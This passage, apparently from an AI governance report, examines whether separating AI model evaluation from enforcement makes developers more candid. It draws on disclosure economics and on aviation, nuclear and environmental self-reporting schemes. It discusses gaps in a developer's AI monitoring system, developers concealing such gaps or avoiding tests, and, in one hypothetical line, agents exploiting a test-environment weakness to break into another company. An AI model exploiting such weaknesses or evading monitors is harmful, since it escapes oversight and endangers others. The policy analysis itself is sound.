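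Later writers often describe the choice as one between a watchdog and a sheepdog. A watchdog checks what officials did against rules and standards, and reports any failures to parliament and the public. A sheepdog works more closely with officials and tries to steer them towards better management before things go wrong. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, associated the first role with accountability and the second with learning.

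According to the article, many writers think it is hard for an audit office to combine auditing with advising. One objection is that advice compromises independence, because an office that tells a ministry how to run a programme may later have to audit the results of its own recommendations. Audit offices may also avoid giving advice under a minority government, because they want to look neutral.

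The opposite worry is that an auditor makes officials defensive. Peter Triantafillou, a Danish political scientist, argued in 2020 that if auditors show their independence by publishing mostly criticism and ignoring successes, officials may innovate less, avoid responsibility and lose motivation. This is closer to the worry about AI developers, although an official who avoids risk is not necessarily hiding anything.

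*Performance Audit and Public Policy Evaluation* concludes that the roles can coexist. It predicts that audit offices that evaluate policies will move away from sanctioning wrongdoing and towards risk warnings and advice. The GAO and the Cour des comptes each hold both mandates, but this does not show that officials speak as openly to them as they would to a body that only evaluates.

### What the evidence says about candour

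None of these studies directly tests whether officials tell evaluators more when the evaluators are separate from auditors or investigators. Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas measured how well developed the UN's evaluation functions were, but staff can withhold information even from an evaluator with a good budget and sound methods. The 2025 article takes its claims about defensive officials from the work it reviews and does not measure the effect itself.

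The closest evidence is the UN inspectors' finding that agencies made little use of evaluation reports. Even agencies with well-developed evaluation functions made only average use of them, and the inspectors associated low use with an emphasis on accountability over learning. That fits the theory that people learn less from an evaluator who is there to hold them to account. But managers can ignore a report even if everyone was frank with its author, and the association does not show which caused the other.

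Researchers could use the World Health Organization's 2014 move to study candour more directly. They could take problems that audits or investigations later uncovered and compare how many of them staff had mentioned to evaluators before and after the move. They would need to allow for other changes in the organisation, and they would miss any problem that was never uncovered. But they would at least be counting what staff had told evaluators, which a maturity score does not do.

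## Why might a developer tell an evaluator less when findings can be punished?

Economists have long studied when firms gain by hiding bad news about their products from customers, or by never finding it out. Applied to AI developers, their models suggest that a developer may be less candid if a regulator punishes what an evaluator finds, but that other kinds of penalty can make it more candid.

### Three ways to tell an evaluator less

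Suppose the company in the opening example already suspects a gap in its monitoring system, and a regulator will fine the company for any serious gap the evaluator finds.

The company could withhold what it already knows. An engineer who has seen the monitor fail might answer every question truthfully without mentioning the failure, or managers might leave a memo about it out of the files they give the evaluator. This is risky for the company because someone who has read the memo may talk, and the memo would then prove that the company knew.

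When findings can be punished, a developer is safer not running a test that might reveal a safety gap, because its staff can then honestly say they know of none. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on how buyers learn about quality, give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the results. Avoiding a test can do more damage than hiding its result, because a company can still fix a gap it has found and hidden.

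The company could also narrow the evaluator's scope. It might let her test the monitor on short coding tasks but not on the long research tasks where the company expects trouble. Her report would be accurate, but readers might take it as good news about the whole system. A simple pass/fail certificate can also hide information, because a buyer who sees a pass does not learn how narrowly the product passed. According to the economics paper *Test Design*, such certificates are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose what information to provide.

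Even a legally required test may be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that US rules made bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

### When silence counts as bad news

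Hiding bad news does not help a firm if everyone assumes silence means the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions this assumption leads firms to disclose everything voluntarily, a process economists call "unravelling".

In an invented example, five developers have each tested a model and know how much damage to expect from it: $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million. Customers know these five figures but not which developer has which. A developer loses a dollar in sales for each dollar of damage customers expect from its model.

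If every developer stays silent, customers expect the average, $30 million, from each. The two developers with the safest models therefore publish their results. The other three average $40 million, so the developer with the $30 million model publishes too. The remaining two average $45 million, so the one with the safer model publishes. The last developer stays silent, but customers can work out that its figure is $50 million.

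The argument applies beyond shops. Milgrom describes a "persuasion game" between a decision-maker and someone who wants to influence the decision, such as a regulator and a regulated firm. The firm may conceal facts but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator assumes that whatever the firm holds back is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

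Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result. Products must differ along a single, well-defined dimension of quality. Each seller must have complete knowledge of its own product's quality, which buyers lack, and be able to disclose it for free. Sellers must either have no competitors or not act strategically against them. Buyers must be alike, value any improvement in quality, know the range of quality on offer and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

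Several of these fit AI poorly. A model may be harmless in biology and dangerous at hacking, so there is no single ranking of developers from best to worst. Disclosure can hurt a developer if it shows rivals how a system works. The public does not know how risky AI models are in general, and good news about one model could still alarm people about all of them. Dranove and Jin use a similar point to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to disclose long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others.

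The most important assumption here is that firms know their own quality. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a firm can hide bad news if customers think it may simply not have tested. Suppose five more developers have not tested their models, and customers expect $30 million of damage from each. The developers with figures of $10 million, $20 million and $30 million still publish. The other seven stay silent, and customers who can't tell them apart expect about $34 million of damage from each. The two developers with the worst results now gain by staying silent.

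A fine can stop the process even if everyone has tested. Suppose a regulator fines any of the original five developers $15 million for admitting to expected damage of $30 million or more. The developer with the $30 million model would then lose $45 million by publishing but only $40 million by staying silent with the two developers whose models are worse, so all three stay silent.

The regulator could instead punish the five developers for concealing bad findings rather than for admitting them. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled firms that risk lawsuits for failing to disclose bad news. The threat of litigation led these firms to volunteer less good news, but Marinovic and Varas concluded that stricter law could still be an efficient way to get information to investors. Neither penalty gives a developer a reason to run new tests.

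### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Forcing firms to publish their test results, in order to prevent concealment, can discourage them from testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded, in a result they called paradoxical, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is compulsory.

The paradox comes from how customers interpret silence. When disclosure is voluntary, they suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and hidden a bad result, and the seller can dispel this suspicion only by testing and publishing. If the law requires sellers to publish every result, customers assume that a silent seller has not tested, so it can skip the test without being suspected of hiding anything. Polinsky and Shavell note that Matthews and Postlewaite studied testing that costs nothing, so sellers in their model do not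 skip tests to save money.

Polinsky and Shavell's own model adds the cost of testing. A firm that may keep quiet can advertise a good result and hide a bad one. A firm that must publish loses sales after a bad result, so a test is worth less to it. In their notation, *h* is the harm a product causes and π(*h*) is the firm's profit when customers know *h*. Under compulsory disclosure a test is worth

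E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

to the firm, which is its average profit if customers learn the true harm, minus its profit if they assume average harm. This is always positive, so a firm will still pay for a cheap enough test. But it is less than the test would be worth if the firm could hide the result, so fewer firms test.

Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes firms that have tested reveal more, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, so more good news comes out. If a government could perfectly regulate how much firms test, Polinsky and Shavell would have it require disclosure as well, but they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing that well.

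More testing is not always better, however. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that voluntary disclosure can lead people to spend too much on information, and that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers. A seller may pay for a test only to get a better price, without improving what it sells. This is less of a concern when a developer tests an AI safeguard, because it can use the result to fix the safeguard.

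Sellers in these models are reluctant to test because a bad result could lose them customers, not because they could be fined. A fine for a bad result should discourage testing in the same way, because it also makes a bad result more expensive.

### Why a smaller penalty can bring more reports

A regulator can encourage firms to report violations while still punishing them. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that examines each person with probability *p* and imposes a fine *s* on anyone it finds has done harm. Someone who reports the harm himself pays a smaller fine *r*, and the authority does not examine him. He will report if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*, his expected fine if he says nothing.

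Suppose the authority catches a quarter of violators and fines them $60 million. A violator that stays silent then pays $15 million on average, so it loses nothing on average by reporting itself if the fine for doing so is $15 million. Deterrence does not weaken, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay $15 million either way. The authority saves money because it does not have to examine companies that report themselves, and companies that dislike risk benefit from knowing what they will pay.

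Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why people still fail to report violations. The discount for reporting may be too small, or violators may underestimate the fine or their chance of getting caught. Some know that the authority is unlikely to catch them in particular. Others do not realise they have broken a rule, like a firm that does not know the law regulates a chemical it uses. In 1994 Kaplow and Shavell thought discounts in practice were often too modest. How much companies respond to larger discounts is an empirical question.

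A reduced penalty for self-reporting can lead a developer to report the faults it knows about, but even a reduced penalty is a reason not to look for others.

### An example with one test and one inspector

Suppose a developer's monitoring system has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault. A test costs $1 million and always finds the fault if there is one, and the repair then costs $10 million. An undetected fault costs the developer $30 million in emergency work and lost business.

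With no penalties, testing costs $1 million plus a 20% chance of a $10 million repair, or $3 million on average. Not testing carries a 20% chance of losing $30 million, or $6 million on average. The developer therefore tests even though no law requires it.

Now a regulator penalises any fault the test finds. Each extra $1 million of penalty adds $200,000 to the average cost of testing, so a penalty above $15 million makes it cheaper not to test. At $25 million, testing costs $8 million on average, while the average cost of not testing is still $6 million. The developer stops testing, so the regulator collects nothing and any fault stays in the system.

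The regulator then hires a separate inspector, who finds a quarter of the faults that developers have not tested for. For each fault the inspector finds, the developer pays a $60 million fine on top of the $30 million it loses anyway. Not testing now costs the developer $9 million on average. Testing is again cheaper, at an average of $8 million, which includes the risk of a $25 million penalty for what the tests find. If the regulator also protects test findings from any penalty, the average cost of testing falls to $3 million.

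| Rule | Average cost of testing | Average cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | $3 million | $6 million |
| $25 million penalty for faults the test finds | $8 million | $6 million |
| The same penalty, plus the inspector | $8 million | $9 million |
| No penalty for faults the test finds, plus the inspector | $3 million | $9 million |

Protected evaluation and credible enforcement can therefore support each other, because protection lowers the developer's cost of looking for faults and inspection raises the cost of not looking. But with the $25 million penalty, testing pays only if the inspector finds more than one in six untested faults.

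Even when testing pays, the developer may not report what it finds. Suppose the inspector still has a one-in-four chance of discovering a fault after the developer has found, repaired and concealed it. Hiding the fault would cost $15 million on average and reporting it would cost $25 million, so the developer would test and keep the result to itself. Following Kaplow and Shavell, the regulator could cut the penalty for reported faults to $15 million. Testing and reporting would then cost $6 million on average, still less than the $9 million for not testing, and the developer would gain nothing by hiding a fault.

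This smaller penalty gives the developer more reason to prevent faults than complete protection does. If the developer could halve the chance of a fault to 10% by spending $2 million on better engineering, complete protection would mean it saved only $1 million in expected repairs, so it would not spend the money. With a $15 million penalty for reported faults, it would save $2.5 million in expected repairs and penalties, so the engineering would be worth paying for.

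A regulator would need to know a good deal about the developer's costs to choose the right penalty, and setting it too high could end the testing. Complete protection from penalties avoids that mistake, but it should depend on the developer fixing what it finds. Otherwise, a developer could gain immunity by testing and then leave a fault that does it little harm but endangers others.

### Costs that the example leaves out

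The risk to its reputation can discourage a developer from testing even when the law protects the findings. If publishing a fault cost the developer $20 million in lost customers, testing would cost $7 million on average, which is again more than the $6 million cost of not testing when there is no inspector. Being open might also win the developer customers, which would lower the cost.

An evaluation can weaken a developer's competitive position whether or not it finds a fault, and protection from fines does not reduce that risk. The evaluator may see techniques that the developer wants to keep secret from competitors, and a competitor may release its model while the developer waits for results.

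The possibility of staff leaks makes it riskier for a developer to hide a known fault, because the regulator may hear about it from staff as well as from the inspector. But if the developer never ran the test, staff have no result to leak. They could reveal only that managers chose not to run it, which might be hard to prove. The threat of leaks could therefore discourage developers from hiding faults, but also from testing for them.

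The largest omission is harm to others, because the $30 million counts only the developer's losses. Suppose the fault would also do $500 million of damage to other people, and the test cost $5 million instead of $1 million. Even with no penalty for what it found, the developer would lose $7 million on average by testing and $6 million by not testing. It would therefore skip the test, leaving everyone else with an average loss of $100 million. Protecting the developer from punishment would not change that decision, since there would be no penalty to remove, but the threat of the inspector's fine would, by raising the average cost of not testing to $9 million.

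A rule that made developers pay for all the harm they caused would also give this developer a reason to test. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so Kaplow and Shavell cap the fines in their model. If a catastrophe could cause more harm than the developer could pay for, the developer would have too little reason to test, even if punishment were certain.

### What AI governance papers say about avoiding scrutiny

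Recent writing on AI governance recognises these incentives but offers little evidence of how strong they are. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a developer could attract public or regulatory scrutiny by disclosing that the models it uses internally work with high autonomy or little human oversight. Disclosing how it divides its computing power could also reveal its strategy and might push rivals to speed up their own research.

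They propose that developers publish only general or redacted summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders in private. They concede that those readers may still find something concerning. But they argue that it is in a developer's interest to identify worrying practices, because it can then act before they lead to serious incidents or enforcement. This holds for the developer in the example as long as the penalty for what it finds stays below $15 million. A higher penalty outweighs the benefit of looking, unless an inspector may also catch developers that do not look.

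*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer simulation of AI companies, evaluators, customers and regulators. The simulated regulators cannot observe what a model can do, so they rely on public scores, incident reports and news coverage. A company's published score on a test can rise but never fall, which is meant to model how results reach the public. Because the simulation assumes selective reporting, it cannot show how often real developers hide a bad result or avoid a test.

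## What happened in other industries when safety findings were shielded from punishment?

Pilots, hospital staff, nuclear plants and polluters have all had ways to disclose safety problems without the usual punishment. This protection seems to have led pilots and polluters to report more. But someone in all of these industries still had the power to punish, and it is hard to tell from the reports how much people left out.

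### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those of other airlines.

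The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces US aviation rules, set up a national reporting scheme in April 1975, but it got little response. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces this to distrust of the FAA. The agency had collected reports of near misses between 1968 and 1971. It withdrew the reporters' immunity after about a year, and so few people kept reporting that it ended that earlier scheme. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it for a study of near misses.

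The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA researches aviation but cannot punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

This is the closest any of these industries came to testing the effect of separation itself. The FAA had already decided in 1975 to waive punishment for people who reported, so the waiver alone cannot explain the rise. The change in who received the reports probably explains much of it, but pilots' and controllers' organisations also began recommending the scheme to their members after the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database.

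### How NASA protects a reporter

Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the government's accident investigators. The reporter's name stays on the report in both cases.

An analyst may phone the reporter for details about any other report. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved, sends the reporter the part of the form with their name on it as a receipt, and destroys the original. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that the agency has no authority to correct hazards itself, so it sends anonymous alerts to those who do. In its first quarter, the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts, according to Billings, one of its founders. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the alerts and were acting on 70.

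The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two kinds of protection for people who report safety problems. The first bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

The second helps a pilot whom the FAA catches in some other way, for example because a controller saw her fly at the wrong altitude. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

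- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The incident involved no crime or accident, and did not suggest that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

"Inadvertently" can be a narrow condition. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a pilot who lost the waiver because his conduct, though not deliberate, did not count as inadvertent either.

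### When the FAA cut back the immunity

The waiver was originally much broader. One report protected everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA dropped its investigation once it learned that NASA had a report. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver while keeping reports anonymous. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but could not pursue another 116 because of the immunity. He also complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

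Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that the agency's own procedures had caused much of this. In about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within the required 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. The two sides agreed to keep the waiver but limit it to people who had filed a report themselves and had no earlier violation on record since the scheme began. The FAA would also finish its investigations and record any violation it found.

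Eisenbraun feared that people who no longer qualified for the waiver would stop reporting. Some may have, but the total kept growing. NASA was receiving about 5,500 reports a year before the change, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) puts the later figure at 32,000. Reporting evidently did not depend on immunity for everyone involved, though it may have depended on anonymity and on immunity for the reporter.

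### Why more reports may not mean more candour

NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) puts the average for the first half of 2025 at 11,000 a month. By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports in 50 years, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026.

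These totals depend on many things besides how honest people are. The 39% fall in 2020 came when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. Reporting has also become easier, since people can file online and airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their own systems. One incident can produce several reports because each person needs her own to qualify for the waiver. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed her mistake also has a good reason to report it, even if she would not have reported one that nobody saw.

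Safety organisations interpret report totals in opposite ways. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called the rise in 2023 a sign of "a healthy safety culture". Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's separate scheme for charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats the year's decline as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, although the foundation planned to watch for "reporting fatigue". Either could be right, because a total can rise when people become more open or when more goes wrong.

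A better measure of candour would be the share of known incidents that people reported. NASA made a rough check of this using the FAA's enquiries from 1978. Of about 3,300 enquiries, only 175, or about 5%, matched a report in NASA's files. At that time one person's report would have protected everyone involved, yet in the other 95% of cases nobody had filed one. Some of the people involved may not have known about the scheme, or may not have realised anything had gone wrong.

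The contents of the reports are more encouraging. In 1979 a NASA official told Congress that 70% of them included information about human error, and that people often admitted mistakes they would not tell anyone else about. Without the reports, an enforcer would have struggled to learn about many of these mistakes. But NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air.

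The protection is also of little use if nobody has time to study the reports. The system's director told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997. At that point staff read every report but fully processed only 20%.

### Accident investigators who cannot punish

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airliner crashes in the United States. In 1975, Congress made the Board independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, partly so that the Board could criticise the department freely. The Board can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot fine an airline or change a rule. The Board makes recommendations, and the department has 90 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation addressed to it.

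Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The sole aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. Countries must keep witness statements and cockpit recordings out of other proceedings unless a designated authority decides that the need for them outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

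US law bars people who sue over an accident from using any part of the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence. In practice, the bar covers only the Board's analysis and its conclusion about the probable cause. Lawyers can still use its investigators' factual reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration can punish violations after its own inquiry.

The Board and the FAA are more closely linked than this suggests. The FAA takes part in the Board's investigations, as do airlines and manufacturers, so FAA staff see much of the evidence as it comes in. The Board also hears appeals from pilots whom the FAA has punished, and it upheld the refusal of a waiver in the case Shackelford describes.

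The Board has long claimed that more than 80% of its recommendations are eventually adopted. This suggests that an investigator can have influence without the power to punish, but the Board decides whether a response is good enough to count, and it may avoid recommendations that nobody would accept. The figure also doesn't measure how candid witnesses are. An airline cannot hide a crash, and the wreckage and flight recorders give investigators evidence that witnesses cannot withhold. An evaluator looking for a fault that has not yet caused an accident depends much more on what people choose to tell her.

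England has applied the idea to health care, with stricter secrecy. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023, investigates failures in patient care without assigning blame. The Health and Care Act 2022 classes the information the body gathers as "protected material" and makes it a crime to disclose it without legal authority. Police, regulators and coroners generally need a High Court order to obtain it, and the court must weigh the interests of justice against the harm to future investigations. The investigators may disclose material themselves to address a serious and continuing risk to patients.

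Investigators can compel people to provide information under this "safe space", and regulators and courts can still obtain the hospital's own records. The body is too new to show whether staff now speak more freely. In 2025 a review for the government by Penny Dash, a doctor and health service leader, recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. If that happens, the regulator will need an internal barrier to keep what staff tell investigators from its enforcement teams, which are now in a separate organisation.

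### Private reviews of nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American power companies realised that an accident at one plant could threaten the whole industry. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work, interview them and grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO gives the company the report in confidence.

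The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the same plants. It stations inspectors permanently at each one, publishes most of their findings, and can fine the owner or shut the plant down.

INPO keeps its findings secret mainly from the public. NRC staff can read its plant reviews, and operators must tell the NRC about serious safety problems no matter who discovers them. INPO has also given the NRC reports on plant incidents, on the understanding that they would stay private. A campaign group demanded copies, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them, reasoning that companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information.

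INPO has no legal power to punish, so its influence comes largely from the companies themselves. It has announced plants' grades at meetings of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO in the early 1990s, described the companies as hostages of each other. They also have money at stake, because their mutual insurer takes INPO's assessments into account and federal law may require each reactor's owner to help pay for a serious accident at another owner's reactor.

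Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management privately for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and more than 90% in recent years, and emergency shutdowns have fallen from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience and some poorly performing plants closed. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked a further improvement of about 10% in operating performance to deregulation and to mergers among plant owners.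 Every company joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no American plants outside it for comparison.

High output is also a poor measure of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor. The plant had been running normally, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage.

### Polluters who turn themselves in

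Under the 1995 Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a company that finds it has broken an environmental law reports the violation to the EPA, which also enforces the law, rather than to a separate body.

EPA waives the punitive part of a company's fine if the company found the violation through regular checks, reported it within 21 days and corrected it, usually within 60 days of finding it. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance gets a 75% reduction. EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm, and a company cannot use it once an inspector has found the problem.

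More than 10,000 organisations have used the policy to disclose violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to the National Law Review. About 55% of the violations involved breaking a law that requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release.

These numbers look less impressive beside what EPA finds by itself. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed with those found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more likely to involve a failure to report something. The companies may have been hiding worse violations, or never looking for them. But part of the difference could be due to EPA, if it sends inspectors where it expects serious pollution.

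*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared how enforcement and legal protection influence companies' decisions to disclose, with data on facilities that used the Audit Policy. An earlier version, *Turning Themselves In*, also considered pressure from local communities and the characteristics of the companies. Facilities were more likely to turn themselves in if they had recently faced enforcement measures or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed.

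Both findings fit the earlier example of the developer and the inspector, but neither is proof. EPA may inspect the facilities with the most violations, which also have the most to disclose. An inspection may also alert managers to problems they had missed. States that grant immunity may differ from other states in other ways that affect disclosure.

Other research is mixed. One analysis of companies that used the Audit Policy found no sign that inspections and enforcement had made them more likely to use it. Research on state laws in the 1990s found that the presence of inspectors strongly motivated companies to audit themselves, but that immunity did not lead them to audit or disclose more. The evidence that enforcement increases self-auditing is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that immunity does, but neither effect is settled.

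The amount of immunity may also matter. Guerrero and Innes compared industries in different states from 1989 to 2003. Pollution tended to fall in states that gave companies limited immunity or kept their audits confidential, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to more self-auditing. Toxic pollution rose in states that gave sweeping immunity, because companies there, like the fully protected developer in the earlier example, had less reason to prevent violations.

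### Did disclosure lead to less pollution?

A company might disclose a small violation to look responsible while it keeps polluting. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined whether disclosure was a sign of real improvement at facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. It looked at unplanned releases of toxic pollution and how often regulators inspected.

On average, facilities that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later had fewer of these releases, and regulators inspected them less. But Toffel and Short found evidence of both effects only among facilities that already had good records, not among those with a history of violations, where a regulator would most like to see improvement.

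In the final, more positive version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that companies that disclosed violations improved their compliance and environmental performance, and so deserved the lighter scrutiny. But companies chose whether to disclose, so those that did may already have been planning to improve.

Fewer inspections are a reward that some companies may value more than a smaller fine, and this could attract companies that want to keep inspectors away. Toffel and Short argue that a gesture of good faith is informative only if it is too hard for a bad company to imitate. Reporting a late form is easy, so a regulator that relaxed its inspections in return for such disclosures could make serious violations easier to hide.

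EPA has also had trouble following up on what companies tell it. When a company discloses something other than a routine reporting violation, the agency usually acknowledges receipt. It decides whether the company qualifies for a smaller fine only if it later considers enforcement. In 2022 an official review criticised EPA's handling of disclosures, and the agency agreed to train staff and improve the system. Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone* (2022), written for the law firm's clients, predicted that EPA would respond faster to serious violations, especially possible crimes and imminent hazards.

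### Few companies, and few places to hide

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because thousands of others fly similar aircraft on similar routes. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and they differ in ways that outsiders can recognise. A detailed account of a gap in one company's monitoring system might identify the company, and perhaps the employee who reported it, since only a few people may know how that system works. Removing enough detail to protect them could make the report useless to other developers.

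INPO works without anonymity, but most of its members were regional monopolies when they founded it, so a company lost few customers by showing another how it ran its plant. AI developers compete directly, and they worry about revealing methods as well as faults. They do share one of the nuclear industry's motives for cooperating, because an accident at one developer could bring new restrictions on all of them.

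### Individuals and companies have different things to lose

People who report safety problems to NASA mostly want to keep their licences, and the FAA can help by waiving a suspension. An AI company may worry more about lawsuits, customers and competitors, and a regulator's promise not to impose fines would not address those worries. Companies that disclose their own violations are a closer comparison.

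Unlike pilots, airlines and manufacturers report their own apparent violations directly to the FAA under its *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), as polluters do to EPA. In an earlier circular on the program, the FAA promised a letter of correction instead of a fine. These companies have disclosed violations to an enforcer without going through a neutral body, which is evidence against the idea that separation is always necessary, but it doesn't show that they disclosed everything they would have told a neutral body.

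Employees of AI companies are more like the pilots. An engineer could report a fault that her managers would prefer to keep quiet, if someone outside the company could receive her report and protect her. But pilots fear punishment from the FAA, which agreed to the waiver. The engineer has more to fear from her employer, as the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed found, and a regulator's waiver would not save her job.

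### Protection needs rules and someone to enforce them

A pilot knows what altitude the controller assigned, and a factory operator can look up the pollution limit, so both can usually tell whether they have something to report and whether the protection covers it. AI developers have fewer agreed standards. If a monitoring system misses one harmful action in ten, the developer may not know whether that is a violation, an ordinary limitation or a better result than its competitors get. It would then not know whether immunity for "violations" applied, so an AI scheme would need to protect defined kinds of evidence, such as test results or interviews.

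A similar rule for AI would also need exceptions. The FAA's waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and the EPA does not excuse violations that cause serious harm. The AI rule might protect a developer that found a weakness in its test environment, but not one whose agents had already used that weakness to break into another company.

In each of these industries, regulators could also learn about problems that nobody had volunteered. Controllers could tell the FAA about a pilot's mistake, the NRC had inspectors inside the plants, and EPA could inspect factories. The protection was valuable partly for this reason, since a pilot gains nothing from a waiver unless the FAA might catch her. Faults inside an AI company are much harder for outsiders to see, and a developer that expects nobody else to discover a fault gains little from a promise that it won't be punished for reporting it.

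## Who evaluates, audits and sanctions AI developers today?

The European Union has one office that can test an AI model, check whether its developer followed the law and start the process of fining it if it did not. Britain and the US federal government have evaluators who cannot punish anyone. California's attorney general can sue developers, but the state has no body that tests their models. Illinois has passed a law that will make developers hire private auditors.

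### Testing by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their safeguards, often before release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot fine them or block a model's release. Parliament has not passed rules for advanced AI, so nobody checks whether developers comply with such rules. British regulators can punish AI companies under the laws they enforce, for example for mishandling personal data, but those violations have little to do with what the institute tests.

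No statute stops the institute from sharing its findings with the rest of the government. A developer that wants its results kept from other officials has to negotiate for that when it agrees to the tests.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, does similar work and also has no power to penalise. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the center, and a draft bill in June 2026 would have given it a basis in law.

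On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary for developers, Newsday reports. The government did not publish the framework for these reviews, and in September a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework stays confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials who vet a model are allowed to pass what they learn to someone who could punish its developer.

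### One office in Brussels

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission supervises these developers through its AI Office and has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 of the act lets the Commission demand documents and information. The office may talk to the developer informally first, but a formal request must state a deadline and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The office has issued its first binding requests of this kind.

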